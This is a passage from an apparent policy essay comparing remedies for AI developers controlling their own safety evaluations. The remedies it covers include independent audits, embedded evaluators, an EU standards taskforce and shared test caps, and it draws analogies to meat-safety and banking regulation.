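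The procedural approach shares a weakness with the American meat rule, which produced many incomplete hazard analyses. When the company convenes the review meeting and invites the participants, they can also settle on a measure that is easy for the company. Using several measures helps only if the company has to publish all the results, because otherwise it can advertise just the best one. Every expiry date gives the industry another chance to argue for an easier measure.

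The argument is strongest against measures that stay the same for years. An outside body can replace its tests every year without letting developers choose them.

### Current proposals for AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the leading developers' safety claims and practices. Auditors could define their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

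They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend this level for all frontier developers, and recommend that the most advanced developers move to the next level soon. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

Their plan is weakest on payment, which the Gujarat reform changed directly. They say researchers should urgently explore alternatives to having the company pay its auditor, but they do not make this a condition. They do recommend a public-interest body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which would gain business from the plan, though they also know from this work how little access evaluators get.

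Outside evaluators could also work inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Less than three weeks later both companies signed the White House accord. Neither the promises nor the accord obliges other developers to follow, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise.

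An embedded evaluator could see the test runs that a company leaves out of its report, which would make it possible to enforce a rule that companies report every test. How well this works depends on who selects and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish without permission. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners in the offices of the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its staff were too deferential to the banks.

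Paskov and colleagues propose a standing EU taskforce of independent researchers to write and update standards for evaluating general-purpose models. The standards would cover sample sizes, how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, and the records others need to repeat a test. The taskforce would sit within one of the advisory bodies created by the AI Act, and would revise its standards often because rigid ones could hold back a young field. The standards would make a weak test harder to defend, but a developer could still run a rigorous test that measures the wrong thing.

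The table shows how much each remedy would take from the developer.

| Remedy | What the developer would lose | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | The chance to revise its choices unseen | All five choices |
| Reporting every test | The choice of which results to show | All five choices |
| Shared core of tests | Measure, test conditions and evaluator for the core | Its additional tests, and pass marks unless the outside body sets them |
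| Assigned evaluators | Evaluator | The other four choices |
| Secret, expiring tests | Measure, test conditions and usually evaluator | Pass mark, unless the outside body sets it |
| Comparison with later outcomes | Nothing in advance | All five choices |
| Audits as Brundage and colleagues propose | Sole control of measures and criteria | Choice of auditor, within limits, and possibly payment |
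| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy about its tests, if the agreement gives full access | Everything the agreement leaves out |
| EU standards taskforce | Some control of test conditions | Pass mark and, in most cases, the evaluator |

Few of these remedies would take the choice of pass mark away from the company. An auditor can establish that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release means weighing its dangers against its benefits. Elected officials have more right to make that decision than either the auditor or the company.

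As a compromise modeled on the output floor for banks, a law could let developers write their own thresholds but cap the score a model can reach on a shared test before its developer has to add safeguards. Regulators would have to review the cap often as the test aged, and developers would probably lobby to raise it each time, as banks have lobbied against the floor.
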